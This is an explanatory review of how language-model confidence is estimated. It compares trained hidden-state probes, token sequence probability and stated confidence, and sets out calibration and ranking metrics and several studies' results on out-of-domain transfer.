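# Hidden-state probes, token probabilities and stated confidence: which stays reliable on unfamiliar data

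## What is being compared, and how confidence is scored

A language model answers almost any question, and its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. Confidence estimation tries to score how likely each answer is to be correct, so that a system can hold back a doubtful answer, pass it to a person, or look up the information. Researchers commonly get this score in three ways. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, the internal numbers that the network computes while it processes text. They can also use the probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer, or ask the model how sure it is and take the figure it writes.

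Probes often do best when the test questions resemble their training questions. On other data, the published results conflict. The probe keeps its lead in some experiments and loses it in others, sometimes to the crudest alternative. Part of the conflict is factual, and part arises because "better confidence" has two meanings that people easily confuse. It can mean scoring right answers above wrong ones, or giving probabilities that match how often the answers are right. Scores that rank the answers perfectly can still be far off as probabilities.

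### One answer, three numbers

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, which city in 1990 became the first in the UK to be a European City of Culture. The model first wrote a chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model produces before its final answer. It then answered York, when the correct answer is Glasgow, and stated its confidence as 85 on a scale from 1 to 100.

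The probe's score is computed first. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer of the network computes a vector of thousands of numbers at every token. Xi and colleagues take the vector at the last token before the answer, after the chain of thought has ended, and use a short formula to turn it into a score of 0.665. The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and produces York. The probability it gave York is the second score, which we will suppose was 0.97. If the chain of thought has already settled on York, the model is very likely to repeat it, whether or not it is correct. The third score is the confidence the model states after its answer, 85, which becomes 0.85.

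All three scores are above one half, but the answer is wrong. One error doesn't show that any of the scores is unreliable, since even with a reliable method, about one in three answers scored 0.665 should be wrong. Telling a good score from a bad one requires a large set of answers.

### The formulas

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function σ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. To find w and b, researchers let the model answer many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and choose the values that make those marks most probable (they minimize the cross-entropy). They don't change the language model itself. Xi and colleagues used 10,000 questions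 from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, with a penalty on large weights. They chose layer 24 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers after testing the candidate layers on additional TriviaQA questions.

Other probes follow the same plan but differ in how they are fitted or which tokens they use. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) probes language models that judge other models' responses. It fits w and b by minimizing the squared difference between p and the outcome, and uses the activations at the last token. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over all the tokens of the response. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines positions including the line break just after the answer and the colon before the stated confidence.

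The place of reading matters because it fixes what the score can be about. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, writes x for the prompt, z for the thinking trace, ŷ for the answer, and c = 1 if the answer is correct, and keeps two quantities apart:

p_question = P(c = 1 | x) and p_answer = P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ).

Confidence can refer to the chance that the model will solve a question at all, or to the chance that the particular answer it has given is right. A probe that reads the end of the chain of thought falls between the two, because the model has already processed the question x and written the chain of thought z but has not yet given its answer ŷ. A related score, P(IK), for "I know", is meant to estimate the first quantity. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic obtained this score by training an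 added output together with the whole model, so it is similar to a probe but not strictly one.

Sequence probability needs no fitting. A model writes an answer y of L tokens one token at a time, each given the tokens before it, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(y_L | y₁, …, y_(L−1), x).

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, list it as Maximum Sequence Probability, or MSP. (Readers who go to the papers should know that some, Radharapu and colleagues among them, use the same three letters for maximum softmax probability.) Long answers fare badly under a product. An answer of one token with probability 0.9 scores 0.9, while ten tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.35. The length-normalized form takes the L-th root,

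P(y | x)^(1/L),

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and gives 0.9 in both cases. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use this form for their main comparison.

Both forms measure the probability of a string of words, which is not directly the probability that the answer is right. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" make the same claim but compete for the same probability, so even a model that has learned the fact well may divide probability among several wordings. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, regard this as a major limitation of the method because the score depends on how the model words a claim, while users want to know about the claim itself. The text before the answer matters too, and Kim and Kang show that the choice of this text can change which method performs best.

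P(True) avoids the problem of wording. Kadavath and colleagues show the model the question together with a proposed answer, which may be the model's own, and ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability of option (A) as the next token. In the York case, the prompt would contain the question and the word York, so other ways of phrasing the answer would not affect the score. This requires one more pass through the model. Mahaut and colleagues call this technique surrogate token probability and treat it as a hybrid of sequence probability and the direct question. They use P(True) more broadly, for the probability a model assigns to a statement being true, however it is measured.

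Stated confidence comes from asking the model directly. In a widely used prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ask for the model's best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Xi and colleagues ask for a whole number from 1 to 100 and divide it by 100. The model produces this number the same way it produces all other text, and nothing in the network forces the number to agree with the token probabilities or with anything a probe can read. The number is sometimes missing or garbled, so Xi and colleagues also report coverage, the share of responses for which a method returns a usable score.

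### One score has a training set

The probe's score of 0.665 in the York case comes from training on 10,000 trivia questions with marked answers. The 0.85 was not fitted to marked answers, and the 0.97 would not have been either. Every experiment on the subject has this difference between methods. Mahaut and colleagues note that trained probes, unlike the other methods, require labelled data and access to the model's weights. The need for access limits who can use probes. Many commercial services return only text, so stated confidence may be the only one of the three methods available to their users.

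In this literature, data are "unfamiliar", or out-of-domain, when they come from a different dataset, task, language or source than the probe's training data. The language model's own training data may still include thousands of similar questions. For example, school arithmetic problems are out-of-domain for a probe trained on trivia, even though they are ordinary for the model. Of the three scores, only the probe has a clear definition of "in-domain". The other two can also get worse on such data, but for other reasons.

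Token probabilities and stated confidence can also be fitted to data, which makes them less distinct from probes. Developers can finetune a model to state better confidence numbers, and Kadavath and colleagues improve P(True) by putting worked examples from the test in the prompt. A score adjusted this way also has a domain it was fitted to, and a comparison that ignores this makes the score look more reliable than it is.

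### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition of calibration. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every level:

P(correct | score = p) = p, for all p from 0 to 1.

No finite test can check this at every p, so researchers sort the answers into bins by score. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares the mean score in each bin with the share of correct answers there and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

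ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|,

where bin m holds n_m of the n answers, acc_m is their accuracy and conf_m their mean score. Zero is perfect. The result depends on the bins. Ten bins of equal width are standard, though Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Radharapu and colleagues, who count the sensitivity to bin size as a known weakness, prefer the Kuiper statistic. For this they sort the answers by score, add up the differences between outcome and score as they go (with extra weight on high scores), and take the distance between the highest and the lowest point of the running total.

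Discrimination measures only how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dividing every score by ten would ruin calibration but leave AUROC unchanged. When a test includes several answers to each question, a score can raise the usual pooled AUROC merely by separating questions the model can handle from questions it can't. Xi and colleagues therefore add a within-question AUROC, which compares only right and wrong answers to the same question.

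The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) also concerns order, but it starts from a practical task. Throw out the least certain answer, then the next, and so on, and plot the average quality of those that remain. A good score makes the curve rise quickly. PRR places the area under this curve between two reference points:

PRR = (AUC_score − AUC_random) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_random).

PRR compares a confidence score with two baselines, one that rejects answers at random and an "oracle" that rejects the worst answers first. A PRR of 1 means that the score does as well as the oracle, 0 means that it does no better than random rejection, and a negative value means that it tends to reject the good answers. Unlike AUROC, PRR doesn't require each answer to be classed as right or wrong. Stacey and colleagues use it mainly with AlignScore, which automatically grades how well an answer agrees with a reference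 text on a continuous scale. Kim and Kang report a related measure, AURC, which is the average error rate over a similar rejection procedure, so lower is better.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one). It measures calibration and discrimination together, and lower is better. It also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of answers that are correct. If half the answers are correct, a constant confidence of 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, which Kadavath and colleagues give as the chance level for two-way choices. If only one answer in ten is correct, a constant confidence of 0.1 gives 0.09, even though it doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A low Brier score on a very hard test may therefore mean little more than that nearly all the answers were wrong and confidence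 was low throughout.

### Ten answers, two scores

These measures can give very different results. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five correct and five wrong. Score A gives 0.95 to every correct answer and 0.85 to every wrong one, while Score B gives 0.5 to all ten.

Score A is higher for the correct answer in all 25 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so its AUROC is 1. Its probabilities are poor, though. In the bin around 0.95 every answer is correct and the gap is 0.05, while in the bin around 0.85 every answer is wrong and the gap is 0.85. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.45. (With five bins instead of ten, all the answers would fall into one bin with a mean score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.50, so the ECE would be 0.40.) The Brier score is half of 0.05² plus half of 0.85², or 0.3625.

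Score B ties all 25 pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its single bin has a mean score and an accuracy of 0.5, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is 0.25.

| | AUROC | PRR | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.3625 |
| Score B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Score A after ideal recalibration | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B has the better ECE, but its score carries no information about any single answer. Anyone who picks A for its better AUROC may then read 0.85 as "probably right" for five answers that are all wrong. Neither metric is enough on its own to choose between them. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, is better for B here, but it doesn't settle the choice either.

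The reason is in the table's bottom row. Recalibration means fitting a map from raw scores to probabilities on labelled examples. Guo and colleagues describe several such maps. Platt scaling takes z, the raw output before the sigmoid, and returns σ(a·z + b), with a and b fitted to the examples. Temperature scaling is simpler and only divides z by one number, the temperature. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. For score A, a step function that sends 0.85 to 0 and 0.95 to 1 removes the whole error. Temperature scaling could not do this, because dividing z by a positive number never moves a score from above one half to below it. No map helps score B, because it has only one value. A score that ranks well but is badly calibrated can therefore be repaired if labelled examples are available. However, the methods that Guo and colleagues review all assume that the calibration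 examples and the test examples come from the same distribution, and this assumption fails on unfamiliar data.

### What can change when the data change

A probe learns from pairs of activations h and outcomes y (correct or not). A new dataset can differ from these training pairs in different ways, which harm the probe's predictions differently.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of activations, P(h), changes, but the probability of being correct given the same activations, P(y | h), does not. For example, a table of heart-attack risk by age and blood pressure might be based on patients in a university town and then used in a seaside town with many pensioners. The patients differ, but a 70-year-old with a given blood pressure has the same risk in both towns. The table still works if the original data included enough 70-year-olds. If their risk was estimated by extending a line beyond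 the patients in the data, it may be far off. A linear probe can be wrong for the same reason when it is applied to activations outside the range of its training data.

Under label shift, the base rate of correct answers, P(y), changes, but the distribution of hidden states among correct answers and among incorrect ones, P(h | y), stays the same. Flu causes the same cough in January and July, but far fewer people have it in July, so a cough is then less likely to mean flu. If only the base rate changes, a doctor who still uses January's probabilities in July will rank patients correctly but overestimate every patient's chance of having flu. A probe that gave the right probabilities before such a shift would need only a new bias b, with its weights w unchanged.

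Label shift can also reverse a comparison without any change in the scores being compared. Suppose scores A and B are now tested on easier questions, of which the model gets 90% right. Score A still gives correct answers 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85, but its ECE drops from 0.45 to 0.13. Score B still gives every answer 0.5, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.40. The AUROC of both scores is unchanged, but A now has the better ECE because an overconfident score looks well calibrated when the model is nearly always right.

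The most damaging change is in P(y | h) itself, the relation between activations and correctness. A traveller who learned in France that a nod means yes will misread nods in Bulgaria, where a nod traditionally means no. The gesture carries as much information as before, but the rule for reading it no longer applies. Similarly, a probe can rank answers poorly as well as lose its calibration, and its AUROC can even fall below 0.5. Adjusting b won't fix this, because the probe needs new weights trained on new labels.

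Real datasets mix these kinds of shift. Moving from trivia to mathematics, for example, makes answers longer, changes the base rate of correct answers and may change which internal signal indicates correctness.

### Two ways to run the test

Stacey and colleagues test how well probes work on unfamiliar data by holding each test set fixed and changing the training data. They train probes in five settings: on the matching training data, on a broad mixture that excludes the matching dataset, on one other dataset for the same task, on several datasets for a different task, and on one dataset for a different task. The amount of training data is the same in every setting. Because the questions, answers and base rate also stay the same, any drop in a probe's result comes from the change in training data. Sequence probability doesn't depend on the probe's training data, so its result is the same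 in all five settings and serves as a fixed baseline.

The other way is to train one probe and test it on new datasets. Xi and colleagues train on TriviaQA, then test on TriviaQA and three other collections of factual questions. Radharapu and colleagues train on one collection of judging tasks and test on two others, JudgeBench and RewardBench. This is closer to practice, where a company builds a probe once and customers ask whatever they like. The results are harder to interpret, though, because the new test set may be more difficult or have a different base rate, which can change the result even for stated confidence, which involves no training. A fall in the probe's AUROC from one test set to the next may therefore reflect harder questions rather than a failure of transfer. Telling the two apart would require a second probe, trained on data like the new test set, to show how well a probe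 can do there. Without it, the fair comparison is between the probe and the other methods on the same answers.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) combine the two designs in *From Signals to Transfer*. They pair training and test sets from seven datasets and report results separately for pairs within the same dataset, pairs across datasets for the same task, and pairs across tasks. The first design corresponds to comparing pairs that share a test set, and the second to comparing pairs that share a training set.

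## Early reports that the probe's lead does and does not carry over

Four studies from 2024 compared probes with simpler scores, and their results on unfamiliar data conflict. All four used open-weight models of 7 to 47 billion parameters that are now well out of date, so their numbers are only of historical interest. Their set-ups still matter because much of the conflict comes from differences in the training data and in the scores each study compared with the probe.

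### A large lead over weak rivals

Mahaut and colleagues tested eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families on two tasks. In one, the model reads a statement and the score has to separate true statements from false ones. The true statements came from Lama T-REx, a set of about 34,000 facts extracted from Wikipedia, such as "Victor Hugo was born in France." The researchers made a false version of each fact by swapping in another item of the same type, such as "China" for "France." They trained a small three-layer network on layer 24 activations from 54,000 statements and tested it on another 13,600.

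The other task was to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly, which is what P(IK) estimates. They trained on 11,000 questions from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, and tested on 2,800. These models answered only 11% to 27% of the questions correctly.

They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) but did not measure calibration. Like AUROC, AUPRC depends only on the ranking, but its chance level is the share of positive cases, which is 0.5 for the balanced statements and as low as 0.11 on PopQA.

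On the statements, the probe beat sequence probability by 0.3 on average. Stated confidence came close to the probe only with Mistral-7B-Instruct. On PopQA, the probe did best with every model, while the other methods were mostly near chance. These results are the basis for the often repeated finding that trained probes are the most reliable estimators of factual confidence.

However, the baselines were weaker than their names suggest. In the PopQA test, the methods produced their scores before the model had answered, so "sequence probability" meant the probability of the words in the question. In the T-REx test, it meant the probability of the whole statement. Neither test included the usual version, which is the probability a model gives to its own answer. The probe also had the advantage of training on the same dataset.

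Mahaut and colleagues then tested whether the T-REx probes transferred to PopQA without retraining. They turned PopQA into statements of the form "The answer to this question is that", half of them true. AUPRC ranged from 0.59 with Falcon-7B-Instruct to 0.81 with Falcon-40B-Instruct, and each model scored 0.15 to 0.31 lower than on T-REx. The researchers interpreted this as substantial generalization, and the scores are above the chance level of 0.5. But they reported no other method on these statements, so we can't tell whether the probes still outperformed the alternatives.

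### Subtracting what token probabilities already give

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared the transferred probe with a rival method. They tested four models (Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each with its instruction-tuned version) on ten datasets, which included trivia, questions about film roles, arithmetic word problems, the sentiment of film reviews, and puzzles about which person a pronoun refers to. The models answered freely, and the researchers marked each answer right or wrong, so the probe judged the model's own answers instead of ready-made statements.

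Orgad and colleagues first found that a probe's performance depends on which token's activations it reads. In a response such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer. Focusing on the exact answer also improved a confidence score based on logits, the raw values a model computes for tokens before converting them into probabilities. The score, which was the lowest logit in the text, reached 0.63 over the whole response and 0.75 over the exact answer alone.

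Next they trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. Most of the AUROCs exceeded 0.5, which looks like evidence that the activations mark correct answers in the same way across tasks. To see why this is weak evidence, take a probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct trained on TriviaQA and tested on the arithmetic set, Math:

1. Find the layer and token at which a probe works best on Math.
2. Train a probe at that layer and token on TriviaQA answers.
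3. Score the model's answers to the Math problems with this probe and compute the AUROC. If it is below 0.5, replace it with one minus itself.
4. Compute the AUROC of the lowest exact-answer logit on the same Math answers. It is 0.71.
5. Subtract the logit's AUROC from the probe's.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probe scored 0.70 at the third step. On its own, this score would suggest that the probe had learned something from trivia that also holds in arithmetic. But subtracting the logit's score gives −0.01, so the model's output would have given a slightly better ranking, with no labelled data or training. The probe may even have learned much the same thing as the logit, since the network computes its logits from its activations.

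The third step makes an above-chance score even weaker evidence. Orgad and colleagues wanted to credit probes whose signal flips between datasets, so they counted an AUROC of 0.30 as 0.70. This means no score can fall below 0.5, and a probe with no information would average about 0.52 on a test the size of Math, which has roughly 650 problems. Someone without labelled answers from the new task also couldn't use a flipped probe, because they would have no way to know it was flipped.

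Few dataset pairs stayed above zero after the subtraction, even though the set-up favoured the probe through the flipping and the choice of layer and token on the test dataset. The main exceptions were pairs that need similar skills. Probes transferred among the sets that test factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies) and among those that test common sense (Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another). Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have many skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one. They could not explain some results, such as the lopsided transfer between TriviaQA and Math.

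The height of the bar varied a great deal between test sets. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, these are the AUROC that a transferred probe had to beat and the AUROC of a probe trained on matching data:

| Test dataset | Lowest exact-answer logit | Probe trained on the same dataset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Movies | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
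| Math | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Winobias | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Winogrande | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| NLI | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.39 |

The logit is nearly useless on the common-sense sets, so a transferred probe can beat it and still be poor. On the factual sets, the logit is good enough that even a probe that transferred without loss would lead by at most 0.10. The probe's in-domain lead on TriviaQA also disappears with the base version of Mistral-7B, where the lowest token probability in the exact answer scores 0.85 and the probe scores 0.84.

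Orgad and colleagues say that the probe's apparent generalization likely comes from information already present in the logits. Equal AUROCs don't show this, since two scores can rank equally well while missing different errors. A direct test would be to combine the transferred probe with the logit score and check whether the pair ranks better than the logit score alone. Comparing AUROCs is enough for choosing a single score, though, and on most unfamiliar tasks the trained probe did little or no better than the untrained logit score.

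### Forty-one training datasets instead of one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by training on a wider range of data. A linear probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane when the space has more than three dimensions, and classifies activations on one side as correct and those on the other as incorrect. Liu and colleagues asked whether a single hyperplane could work for all tasks.

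They first trained a probe on the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B using only TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models into common misconceptions. The probe classified 82.3% of held-out TruthfulQA examples correctly, but averaged only 54.4% across eight other datasets, where chance is 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% on the same eight datasets.

They then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, used up to 41 of them for training, and tested on eight datasets from three tasks: answering factual questions, summarizing and completing sentences. They fitted two kinds of linear probe. One was logistic regression, the standard method described in the previous section. The other, the mass-mean probe, needs no optimization. Its weights are the difference between two averages:

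w = mean(h for correct examples) − mean(h for incorrect examples).

Both probes read a selection of attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues first trained a separate small probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads, then kept the heads whose probes did best on held-out data from the training tasks.

The test used three distances between training and test data. In the cross-task setting, the training data contained nothing from the test task. The cross-domain setting added the other datasets for that task, and the in-domain setting added the test dataset's own training examples. There were two baselines. In self-evaluation, the model chooses between the words "correct" and "wrong" to judge its answer. The other baseline uses the answer's probability and counts the answer as correct if that probability is above a fitted threshold.

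| Average accuracy, % | Cross-task | Cross-domain | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 69.2 | 71.4 | 79.1 |
| Mass-mean probe | 70.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| Self-evaluation | 64.8 | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Answer probability | 60.9 | 62.6 | 67.5 |
| Mean of both probes minus self-evaluation | 5.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |

The two probes' leads over self-evaluation change in opposite directions between in-domain and cross-task tests. Logistic regression's lead falls from 10.4 points to 4.5, while the mass-mean probe's rises from 3.0 to 5.7. The bottom row averages the two probes, so the lead it shows barely depends on distance. Liu and colleagues expected a difference like this, because a probe that is not optimized on its training data has less opportunity to fit accidental patterns in them.

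The gains behind the average were also uneven. Across tasks, the mass-mean probe beat the better baseline by only one to two points on each of the three sets of factual questions, but by 5.4 and 8.8 points on the two summarization sets. The factual questions, where the gains were small, are the closest match to the trivia in the other 2024 studies.

On two further models, the size of the probe's lead depended heavily on the baseline. With Mistral-7B, a base model not tuned to follow instructions, self-evaluation reached only 59.1% across tasks, and the mass-mean probe beat the stronger baseline by 12.8 points. With the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B, self-evaluation reached 72.7%, the mass-mean probe led by only 1.2 points, and logistic regression fell slightly behind. Mahaut and colleagues had predicted that the gap between probes and direct questions would narrow as models became better at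 following instructions, and these results fit that prediction.

### Which differences could explain the conflict

Liu and colleagues' probe trained only on TruthfulQA failed on other data, as did most of the single-dataset probes that Orgad and colleagues transferred. The two groups disagree about whether such probes fail because the model has separate signals for separate skills or because the probes' training was narrow.

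The breadth of the training data is the most natural explanation. A probe trained only on trivia can use any feature that correlates with correct trivia answers, even one that is uninformative in arithmetic, while training on 41 datasets penalizes features that work in only a few of them. Liu and colleagues have good evidence for this. Cross-task accuracy generally rose as they added training tasks, but the number of examples hardly mattered, with ten per dataset doing about as well as 800. Orgad and colleagues also suggest more diverse training as a possible remedy.

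The texts to be judged also differ. Orgad and colleagues' probes judged answers that the model had just produced by choosing the most likely token at each step, so the model had rated even the wrong answers highly. Most of Liu and colleagues' wrong answers were either wrong options from multiple-choice tests or convincing false answers written by GPT-4-turbo. Such answers may be easier to spot, because the model might never have given them itself. They may also carry traces of how they were made. When Liu and colleagues finetuned the whole model on data that included examples from a news summarization set, it told true from false summaries there with 99.4% accuracy, which is suspiciously high for a judgement about facts.

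The two studies also differ in the strength of the baseline they compared with the probes. Orgad and colleagues measured the logit over the exact answer only, which made the baseline much stronger, and they used AUROC, which needs no cut-off. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, so their probability baseline needed a cut-off, which they had to fit on other tasks in the cross-task setting. An answer's probability depends on its length and wording, so a good cut-off for one task can be a bad one for another. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the baseline's accuracy fell from 85.2% in-domain to 68.1% across tasks, although only the cut-off and the worked examples in the prompt had changed. If the baseline had kept its average in-domain accuracy of 67.5%, the probes would have led it by only about 2.3 points across tasks.

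The breadth of the probe's training data probably explains part of the difference, since it is the only factor that Liu and colleagues varied on its own. But they did not test whether a broadly trained probe beats a strong token-probability score on the model's own answers, and Orgad and colleagues did not train on broad data. Stacey and colleagues address that question in a larger 2026 experiment, which keeps the test sets fixed and varies the training data.

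### The same questions without the options

Data can become unfamiliar through a change in question format as well as a change in topic. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) varied the format of MMLU, a test covering 57 school and university subjects, using both the original multiple-choice questions and an open-ended version without the options. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. The six models tested were the base versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, and their chat or instruction-tuned versions.

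They compared three ways of learning from about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 other datasets. The first was a frozen probe, a small network that took the last layer of the unchanged model as input. The second combined the same network with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and so alters what the model computes. In the third, LoRA + Prompt, they dropped the separate network and trained the added matrices so that P(True), the probability of "yes", matched the grades.

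On multiple-choice MMLU, the frozen probe beat the untrained methods, but on open-ended questions it fell well behind LoRA + Prompt. The probe also failed to transfer from multiple-choice training to open-ended tests. LoRA + Prompt did transfer, and after multiple-choice training it beat even a probe trained on open-ended answers.

Kapoor and colleagues also trained classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which encode the meaning of a text and contain nothing from inside the answering model. On open-ended MMLU, these classifiers did about as well as the frozen probe. This suggests that the probe had learned little about the answers, and that much of what it had learned may have been which questions tend to be hard.

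Finetuning alone does not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues finetuned a whole model only on TruthfulQA, it reached 56.5% on their eight other datasets, barely better than the probe and well below self-evaluation. With the broad training mixture, the finetuned model reached 77.7% across tasks, about seven points above the better probe. Finetuning thus seems to need varied training data at least as much as a probe does, and to benefit more from it.

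Kapoor and colleagues also tried LoRA + Prompt on 62 easy programming problems, a kind of task absent from its training data. They compared it with plain P(True), after temperature scaling on examples from the original mixture.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt | ECE, P(True) | ECE, LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.2% | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
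| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21.0% | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 |

Discrimination improved with all three models, while calibration improved with one and got slightly worse with two. An ECE of 0.561 is too high for the scores to be used as probabilities. The test is also very small, with only 62 problems. LLaMA-2-7B solved two of them, so its AUROC of 0.800 depends entirely on how those two were ranked. Still, this is the only one of the four studies to measure calibration on a new task, and it found that a score can rank answers usefully there even when it is unusable as a probability.

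### Results since 2024

Newer work has not changed the picture for familiar data. *Future Confidence Distillation*, from July 2026, confirms the probe's in-domain lead over stated confidence.

Findings on transfer remain split. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that common probes sometimes did worse than zero-shot prompting, in which the model gets the question with no further training or worked examples. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, studied "truth directions", the directions in activation space along which true and false statements separate, and reported good transfer and calibration on some sets of questions.

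## Trained probes against sequence probability as the training data grow less similar

Stacey and colleagues compared broadly trained probes with a strong token-probability score on the model's own answers, which the 2024 studies had not done. They trained more than 2,000 probes using ProbeDrift, a fixed collection of training and test sets.

### The set-up

The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two open-weight models from 2024 that are small by current standards. Three of the test sets call for short answers, averaging 2.1 words: TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions), and CoQA (conversational questions about a passage). The other three call for long answers, averaging 37.5 words: PubMedQA (biomedical questions), XSum, and CNN/DailyMail (both news summarization).

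Every probe learned from 1,800 graded answers. For a probe tested on TriviaQA, they came from these sources:

| Setting | Training data |
|---|---|
| In-domain | TriviaQA |
| Leave-one-out | Nine other datasets, 200 answers each, both questions and summaries |
| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD, a set of medical questions |
| Several datasets, different task | Three summarization sets, 600 answers each |
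| One dataset, different task | SamSum, a set of chat conversations to summarize |

The settings are only roughly ordered by how much the training data differ from the test data. Medical questions may well differ more from trivia than a mixture of summaries does, and Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that changing the task usually changes the topic and difficulty too.

Their main probe is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. It is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that transforms its input in several steps. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the steps have 256, 128 and 64 units, and a sigmoid produces the final score:

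a₁ = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), a₂ = ReLU(W₂a₁ + b₂), a₃ = ReLU(W₃a₂ + b₃), p = σ(w·a₃ + b).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the network learn relations that a linear probe can't represent. Azaria and Mitchell trained the network to separate true statements from false ones. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) uses p directly as a confidence score. Stacey and colleagues instead average the activations over the tokens of the model's own answer and train the network to predict that answer's AlignScore. They fitted one version to the model's middle layer and another to its last.

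Among the competing probes, Lookback-lens uses the share of the model's attention that falls on the input text, and Uhead, a small transformer, uses attention weights together with token probabilities. SATMD and SATRMD measure how far an answer's activations are from those of training examples. Four hybrid methods each combine one of these distance-based probes with sequence probability.

### Short answers

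All figures in this table are PRR, where higher is better.

| Short answers | In-domain | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama: SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Llama: Uhead, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
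| Llama: HUQ-SATMD, a hybrid | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Llama: sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma: SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gemma: sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With Llama, the middle-layer probe leads sequence probability by 0.06 in-domain. It trails by 0.11 when trained on the nine other datasets (the leave-one-out setting), and by 0.22 to 0.31 in the remaining settings. With Gemma, the middle-layer probe trails even in-domain, and the best probe there, Uhead with one layer, leads by only 0.02. The only method that beats sequence probability in any out-of-domain setting is HUQ-SATMD, a hybrid that includes sequence probability itself. It leads by 0.02 with Llama in the leave-one-out setting.

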